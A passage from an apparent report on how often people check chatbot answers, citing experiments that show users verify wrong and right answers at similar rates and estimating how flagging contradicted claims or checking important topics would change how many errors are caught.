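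The experiments suggest that people are about as likely to check a right answer as a wrong one. Kim's participants opened links for wrong answers at 0.9 to 1.0 times the rate for right ones, and in Yazan's experiment the chatbot's errors had no detectable effect on who looked things up. Both experiments used questions with misleading answers, so people may do better with errors that look odd. A chatbot could also direct people's attention, for example by marking claims that its own sources contradict. If it marked 70% of wrong claims and 10% of right ones, and people opened pages only for marked claims, they would check wrong claims at 7 times the rate for right ones (*k* = 7).

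Importance is easier to judge than correctness. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39% of regular AI users said that an important or high-stakes subject prompts them to double-check. Under the same assumptions about citations, pages and noticing, a person who opened the source for half of the cited claims that mattered most to them would catch about 17% of the errors among those claims and act on the rest.
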